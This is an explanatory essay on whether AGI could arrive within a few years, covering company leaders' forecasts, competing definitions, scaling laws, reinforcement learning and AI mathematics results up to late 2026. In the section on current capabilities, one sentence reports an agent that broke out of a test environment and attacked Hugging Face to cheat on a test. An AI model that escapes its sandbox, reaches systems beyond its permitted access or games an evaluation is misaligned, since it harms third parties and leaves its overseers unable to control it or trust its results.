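# Could AGI Arrive Within a Few Years? The Known Routes to Better AI and How They Could Fail Despite Heavy Funding

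## The claim that AGI is a few years away

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Cognitive work includes programming, bookkeeping, legal drafting and running a research project, but not physical work. No such system exists as of December 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, have all argued since January 2025 that one could arrive within a few years, and some independent forecasters agree.

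People who hold this view usually argue that companies already know how to make AI more capable and are spending very large sums on doing so, so AGI does not depend on another great discovery. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes this argument clearly and in plain language. Benjamin Todd first published it in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on the risks of AI.

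### What the company leaders have said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the boldest wording. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date. That June he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In the same post, which Fortune (2025) covered, he expected systems with "novel insights" in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

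By July 2026 Altman had changed his wording again, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). "Singularity" usually means the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. Altman, however, has described a gradual change that begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, so his remark does not imply that he thinks AGI already exists.

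Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In January 2025, according to The Decoder, he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually overtake people over the next two or three years. A month later, after a summit in Paris, Anthropic published a forecast that AI would be like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

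In a January 2026 essay, Amodei said powerful AI might come in as little as one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that if exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", then AI that outdoes people at practically every task "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away. At Davos the same month, in a conversation transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Amodei explained that models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation, which arrives sooner and helps more. He acknowledged that making chips and training models would still take time.

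Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious and more consistent. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a scientific theory as well as prove someone else's. He thought models at the time lacked long-term memory and hierarchical planning, among other things. At Davos a year later, he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade and suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained.

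In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now possible, because he was growing more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said 2030, plus or minus a year, and called some of his peers "way too certain". His estimate has hardly changed, since the three to five years he gave in January 2025 meant 2028 to 2030.

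### The basic vocabulary

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds data to the model, compares the output with a reference, adjusts the parameters so that the next output should be a little closer, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, much of it from the internet. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

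Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Better algorithms get more out of the same calculation, so researchers also use the term effective compute, which accounts for both. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year.

Using a model after it has been trained is called inference. A model can use a little or a lot of inference compute on a question, much as a person can think for a minute or a month. An agent is a model with a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. It makes a plan, takes an action, stores the result and revises the plan, repeating the process until it reaches the goal or gives up.

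A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks to measure a model's "time horizon". Its researchers record how long skilled people need for each task, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time.

### What AI can do in December 2026

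Current AI systems are strongest in mathematics. According to Todd, AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October 2026, and it has also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark its makers had meant to remain too hard for AI.

By September, the best models had passed a time horizon of 16 hours on software tasks at 50% success, beyond the range that METR's original tasks could measure. At 80% success, their time horizon was about three hours. Agents can also attack computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that in July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, to cheat on the test.

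AI performs worse on tasks that have no clear measure of success or require a lot of background knowledge about a particular workplace. Todd gives this weakness and unreliability as the main reasons AI still cannot do most jobs. Customers are nevertheless paying for the most advanced models at a rate of roughly $100 billion a year.

### The argument in five premises

Todd does not number his steps, but his case for AGI within a few years rests on five claims:

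1. The routes are known. Companies can make AI more capable by pretraining larger models, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, by letting models think for longer, and by building better agents.
2. Each route has room to run, so that further spending on it will bring further gains.
3. Together the routes reach AGI and do not stall short of it.
4. Funding will keep them going for as long as that takes.
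5. All of this happens within years, not decades.

Todd's evidence for the known routes is mostly that they have worked so far. Pretraining on more compute produced most of the improvement from GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4 in 2023. Reinforcement learning then produced models that reason through problems step by step, and useful agents followed. He adds that researchers have found a new driver of progress every one or two years, and he expects at least one more by 2030, so his argument relies partly on a route that nobody has found yet.

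He expects all four routes to keep working until at least 2028. By about then, if trends hold, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Todd gets from better models to AGI by extending several trends. Time horizons at 80% success would reach about a month in 2028 and several years soon afterwards. Revenue from the most advanced AI, which has more than tripled every year, would reach about $10 trillion around 2030. He reasons that a system earning that much would have to be close to doing most remote work. He also says the extrapolation could fail if AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, ill-defined ones, in which case it would remain a tool.

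A training run at the 2028 scale might cost around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford out of profits. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which Todd thinks only revenue from AI could justify. Limited supplies of advanced chips, electricity and trained researchers would also start to slow growth at around the same time. He concludes that either AI will become good enough by about 2028 to 2032 to pay for and speed up its own development, or progress will slow markedly. He thinks the company leaders are too optimistic but considers AGI by 2030 a serious possibility.

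The forecast requires all five claims to be true, but what happens if it is wrong depends on which claim is false. If only the timing is wrong, AGI still arrives, perhaps in the late 2030s. If the routes stall short of AGI, the result could be decades of excellent software tools, with people still in charge of most projects. A person can therefore expect AI to improve dramatically over the next two years and still reject the forecast without contradiction.

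### Three milestones that people often confuse

Forecasts of "AGI" differ partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Todd's is the loosest. A stricter one comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the panel's views. A narrower milestone, the automated coder, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it by a choice that an AI company would make.

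| Milestone | What has to be true | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the 80,000 Hours article | A system can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | None stated |
| AGI, for the Forecasting Research Institute panel | A system on the market outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, by the standard of 2025 | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
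| Automated coder, for Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | None stated, though the company would weigh it |

Imagine a system that writes, tests and repairs software better and more cheaply than any engineer at an AI company. Its owners then put it in charge of a small online shop. It orders the same stock twice, gives a discount to anyone who asks, and forgets the terms it agreed with a supplier last month. Sales of one product line fall for weeks before it investigates.

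This system would be an automated coder, because the company would rather lose its engineers than lose the system. It would not be AGI by the panel's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including managing an online shop. Under Todd's looser wording, failing at one occupation would not rule the system out. But poor memory and poor judgement over long periods would also make it bad at a great many other jobs, so it would not meet Todd's definition either.

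A system's cost can also affect which definition it meets. A system that did every desk job superbly but cost fifty times the human wage could satisfy Todd's wording but would fail the panel's.

A forecast date for AGI is of little use without a definition, because definitions vary. In *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*, McKay quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than "almost all", while Hassabis sets a higher one by requiring that a system be able to invent theories. The AI Futures Project has a second milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, which is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" in their forecast charts to mean this milestone, not the automated coder.

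### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress towards any of these milestones is hard to track with a single benchmark, because once the best models score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is better. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Some models have taken both an older, easier benchmark and a newer, harder one, and their results show how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI estimates three quantities together from all the scores: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each benchmark, and a slope α, which measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

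expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. Because ARC-AGI's slope is steeper, a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

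Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the twenty points between those two models would correspond to about a sixteenfold increase.

The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, which would inflate its score. Epoch AI counters this only partly, by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers worked on it, although Epoch controls the index. The scale has no maximum, and no point on it marks AGI. The index also doesn't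 measure any ability that none of the benchmarks tests. If none of them involved running a shop, the imagined coder's failure at that task would not lower its score.

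## Training larger models on more data

Pretraining is the oldest of the four routes, and researchers have measured its returns more carefully than those of any other. Engineers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then calculates the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

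Learning to predict text can teach a model skills such as multiplication. Suppose an invoice lists 12 boxes at £35 each, and the next token is the total. A model that has learned only what invoices look like will spread its probability over many plausible totals, while a model that can multiply will put nearly all of it on 420. Because training rewards accurate predictions, it pushes the parameters towards multiplication, although nobody programmed that in. A larger model has room for more patterns of this kind, and more text contains more of them.

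### What ten times more compute buys

Until 2022, companies spent extra compute mostly on larger models. They were following a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. A team at DeepMind tested that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

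L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so no model can go below it.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly this loss shrinks as the model grows.
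- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having finite data, with B and β playing the same roles.

The last two terms together are the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove.

The team's results suggested that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so they tested this with a model called Chinchilla. It used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the mistake in the 2020 advice to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs.

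With the published constants, Chinchilla's reducible error is about 0.227, of which 0.085 comes from model size and 0.142 from the amount of data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so ten times the compute allows a model and a dataset that are each about 3.2 times as large. The two terms then fall to 0.058 and 0.103. Reducible error drops by about 30%, but total loss drops by less than 4%, from 1.92 to 1.85, because most of it is irreducible.

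The constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A member of Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected fit agrees with the ratio of 20 and is a little more favourable to scaling.

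| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Cut in reducible error from 10 times more compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible error | About 90 times more | About 50 times more |

### Does the law still hold?

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommended ratio barely changes across three versions of the original models' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2%. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will run a model billions of times also wants it to be cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this is why many developers now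 train smaller models on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula has done worse at forecasting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits it to smaller training runs and finds that its predictions for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. The formula's constants are also hard to estimate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the software starts its search from 4,500 different combinations of guesses and keeps the best result.

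The forecasting weakness matters more for the AGI argument. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd expects that a training run in about 2028 could use around 2 × 10^28 calculations, roughly 34,000 times as many as Chinchilla's. Poor predictions over such a gap could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, so they don't show that scaling is about to stop working. But the 30% figure can't be treated as exact at that size.

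Whatever the formula's exact constants, steady gains require exponentially growing inputs, because each further cut of about 30% takes ten times as much compute as the last. Optimists accept this but point out that the inputs have grown exponentially. At fourfold a year, training compute rises tenfold in about 20 months.

### Effective compute

That fourfold growth has three sources. Todd estimates that each year spending on training has grown 2.5-fold, chips have become 1.3 times more powerful, and adapting chips better to AI has contributed a further factor of about 1.3. These multiply to slightly more than four.

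Todd estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. His example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out about two years after GPT-4. He estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. At that rate, training an equally good model two years later would cost about $4 million. DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on a better one.

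If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, then from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2028 the first grows about 1,000-fold and the second about 240-fold. Together they multiply effective compute by about 250,000, close to Todd's figure of 300,000.

Small changes in the annual rates make a large difference over five years. Elsewhere in the same article, Todd says only that companies are on track to "at least triple" their training compute each year. With threefold growth instead of fourfold, the five-year total drops from about 250,000 to 59,000. His figures also cover all training, most of which is now reinforcement learning. Todd acknowledges that pretraining has grown more slowly recently, which he attributes to companies finding better uses for their compute.

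The threefold gain from algorithms is harder to measure than the growth in compute. Researchers usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute to match the old method's loss, the gain is fourfold. This works well when the gain is the same at every scale, but often it isn't. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates what developers gained by switching from the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's. The gain was 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

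So the two factors Todd multiplies are not independent. Some algorithmic gains appear only because models keep getting larger, and those gains would slow if compute grew more slowly. Todd similarly points out that researchers need compute to try out new ideas.

Small-scale tests are also sensitive to details such as which processor is used. In 2026 Anthropic re-ran a test in which its AI models had to speed up the training of a small language model. The earlier runs had used whatever processor was available. On a fixed processor, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 61-fold speed-up, compared with the 42-fold speed-up Anthropic had first published. Neither result measures how much the same tricks would speed up training for a model thousands of times larger, and Anthropic notes that researchers still have to test promising ideas at scale.

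### Running out of text

Hoffmann's formula also shows how much a shortage of data could limit improvement. If developers had no more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could remove only the 0.085 of reducible error that comes from model size. That is 37% of the total reducible error with the published constants and about half with the corrected ones.

If a company used all the compute in Todd's 2028 run for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would need a model with about 13 trillion parameters and 260 trillion tokens of text. That is as much text as two billion books of 100,000 words each. Training smaller models for longer, as companies now do to save on running costs, takes even more text for the same compute. The company could repeat text, but Hoffmann and colleagues studied only runs that used less text than their collection contained, so their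 formula doesn't cover how much a model learns from training on the same text a second or tenth time.

Developers can get round the shortage by training on images and video as well as text. They can also choose better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models trained on higher-quality data need fewer tokens per parameter. Todd's main solution is for models to generate their own training data by solving problems with checkable answers, which he thinks "largely solves the data bottleneck". That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but less convincing for subjects where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. In those subjects, the supply of human writing could still limit what models learn in pretraining.

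### From prediction error to useful ability

Loss is an imperfect guide to usefulness. An invoice, for example, might contain several hundred tokens, of which only one or two depend on multiplication. A model that learns to multiply will hardly lower its average loss, yet it becomes much more useful to an accountant. A 4% fall in total loss could therefore reflect a large gain in ability or just slightly better guesses about punctuation.

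Todd addresses this by comparing compute directly with test results instead of with loss. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of questions meant to challenge language models, scores rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold. When OpenAI trained an improved version of a coding model with 100,000 times more compute, the model solved progressively harder problems that were not in its training data.

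These results strongly suggest that falling loss matters in practice, but they describe averages, and particular abilities can behave differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses emergent abilities, which seem to be missing from small models and then appear in larger ones, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a much larger model will score better overall without knowing whether it will have the skill a particular job requires. Todd notes that some people found the steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

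### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent test of this route came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies largely on internal benchmarks, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's. The scores of Anthropic's best models had been rising along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored clearly above that line.

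Estimates of the jump vary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes later figures from Anthropic that put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. In its report on the model, Anthropic calculated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. The range is wide because the calculation uses only a few models and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately.

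Outside evidence also points to a real jump, at least in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend. But some individual achievements were less dramatic than they sounded. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one simulated attack on a company network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

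The most common explanation is that Anthropic pretrained a much larger model. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, passes on a rumour that the model has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that a model larger than Opus should land above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also suspects larger or better pretraining and guesses that the run took around 10^27 calculations.

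That post raises the good objection that 10^27 is about what the industry's long-term trend would lead us to expect. Todd's figures imply about 2 × 10^25 calculations for GPT-4, so Greenblatt's guess would make the Mythos run 50 times larger, while growth of fourfold a year for three years would make it 64 times larger. If the guess is right, Mythos Preview was not unusually large for its date, though it could still have been a big step for Anthropic if the company's earlier models had fallen behind the industry trend.

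Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, made without much help from AI, and has kept the details secret. Pretraining could still explain the jump, since finding out how to train a much larger model well is itself research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also doubts that AI assistance made researchers productive enough to account for the jump.

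The best evidence for the size explanation comes from Anthropic's next models. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared nine days after Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 followed, and Anthropic found that both were on the old trend line. A research advance that improved models of every size should have put them above it. Only the larger model, Mythos Preview, was above the line, as one would expect if size made the difference.

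Two months after Mythos Preview, its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points is close to the roughly 2.3 expected over two months at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Even the slowest of the faster rates Anthropic calculated in April would have produced a gain of more than four points. The margins of error are several points wide, so the close match is partly luck, but nothing suggests that progress had stayed at the faster pace. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also in line with the earlier Mythos models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model.

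This "return to trend" means that progress has returned to its old speed, while the Mythos models have kept their lead over the earlier line. Wiblin expects the pattern to repeat every year or two, as each company gets enough chips to train a new largest model from scratch.

Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that pretraining still works, four years after Chinchilla. If the rumour about its size is correct, making the model five times larger gained Anthropic about as much as five months of ordinary progress. A company cannot enlarge its models fivefold every five months, so most ordinary progress must come from other sources.

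## Training models on problems with checkable answers

A pretrained model predicts text, and its raw predictions are often poor answers, so companies use reinforcement learning to make models more useful. At first, people rated a model's answers, and a training program adjusted the model towards the ones they preferred. Since 2024, companies have increasingly rewarded correct answers instead, using problems that a program can check. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd estimates that reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half.

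### How the training works

The training program repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question with a known solution or a programming task with automatic tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning before the final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
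4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple formula for the last step when it trained its R1 model:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards an attempt or away from it. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

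This is why the method failed while models were weak. If a problem takes 20 steps and every step must be correct, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve it about once in a million attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% about once in eight. Only the last model would regularly produce correct solutions to reinforce. Todd says the method began to work around 2023, when pretraining had made models reliable enough. The two routes therefore depend on each other, since a better pretrained model lets reinforcement learning work on harder problems.

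Correct attempts are also useful as training data. A company can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer and train the next model on them. If that model can solve harder problems, it will produce harder examples for its successor. The checker removes the wrong answers before training, so the process isn't circular.

Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a quarter of random guesses will pass. Todd thinks OpenAI probably scores individual steps of the reasoning too, which would reduce this problem.

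### From o1 to FrontierMath

OpenAI's o1, from autumn 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. One of its tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but other people can't, even after half an hour of searching the web. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o, and o1 got 70% right, about as many as the experts. Part of the improvement over GPT-4 came from the better starting model.

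In January 2025, DeepSeek matched many of o1's results with R1, using a very simple version of the method and only about $1 million of compute for reinforcement learning. R1 also began to check its answers, consider several hypotheses and back out of mistakes, although nobody had programmed it to. Its success showed that the method was cheap and didn't depend on a secret only OpenAI knew.

Overall progress sped up at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. Wiblin reports that it then rose two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived, but he adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

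The largest measured gains are in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. The model submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or formula, so a computer can mark it. The early reasoning model o1 could solve almost none of the problems. The best score reached about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest set, or all but one of its 41 private problems.

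The rise since 2025 is real but hard to measure exactly, because the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model loses the point for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so some older models probably scored lower than they should have. On the corrected Tier 4 alone, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%.

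OpenAI also funded FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, which could give its models an unfair advantage. An earlier test showed no sign of this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the set. Over two runs, its GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 and five of the other 20.

### The mathematical results of 2026

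Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, but research mathematics requires new proofs, which are much harder to check. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that only expert review could establish whether such proofs were correct.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can automate much of the work of checking proofs. Once someone has written a proof in Lean, a program can check every step, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anyone has understood the proof. People still have to check that the Lean version states the right problem.

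The first prominent result came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Wiblin explains that the model methodically tried ways to disprove the conjecture until one worked. Everything the disproof needed was already in the mathematical literature, but one part came from a branch that few people working on the problem knew. Most mathematicians had also believed the conjecture was true, so few had tried to disprove it.

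Larger results followed within months. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The problem in that title is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove it but got only a smaller new result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent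 checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

These systems can do original work, in that they have proved things nobody had proved before and so could not have copied the answers. It is less clear whether they can produce deep new ideas. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody yet knows whether this proof contains either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

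People had also chosen all the famous problems and stated them precisely, so these proofs don't test whether AI can invent a theory, an ability Hassabis's definition of AGI requires.

### How often does AI succeed?

A list of solved problems does not show how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve (Willison, 2026).

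*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an Epoch AI test that counts failures as well as successes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 important unsolved problems that Erdős had posed or studied. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

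Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. After more than $220,000 of compute, it had solved five problems. It solved one of them in all six of its attempts, while 172 attempts at other problems on the list all failed. So luck explains only part of the results, because Astra could reliably solve some important open problems but not most of them.

The test probably understates Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because nobody had yet translated one of the theorems it relied on into Lean.

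By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty, yet a quarter were solved in about two months. The count includes any problems solved by people, and it is not known how much OpenAI spent on its solutions.

These results came from more than reinforcement learning. OpenAI also attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, and its models wrote more than 100 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The results are therefore strong evidence that several routes work well together in mathematics, but they don't show how much each one contributed.

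### What more compute buys

The best-known estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is pessimistic. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI varied the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and how much the model could think about each question in the other.

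Increasing the compute used for thinking a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. In a later chart for o1's successor, o3, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate.

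Ord concludes that ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think for three times as long. He estimates that matching the improvement from one full GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The second figure is much less certain, because it combines his reading of the charts with other researchers' rough estimates of how thinking compares with pretraining.

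Companies accepted these poor returns because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that a tenfold increase cost them little. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a model whose pretraining compute stays fixed.

| Reinforcement learning compute, compared with pretraining | Increase in total training compute if reinforcement learning grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
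| Equal | 5.5 times |
| Ten times as much | 9.2 times |

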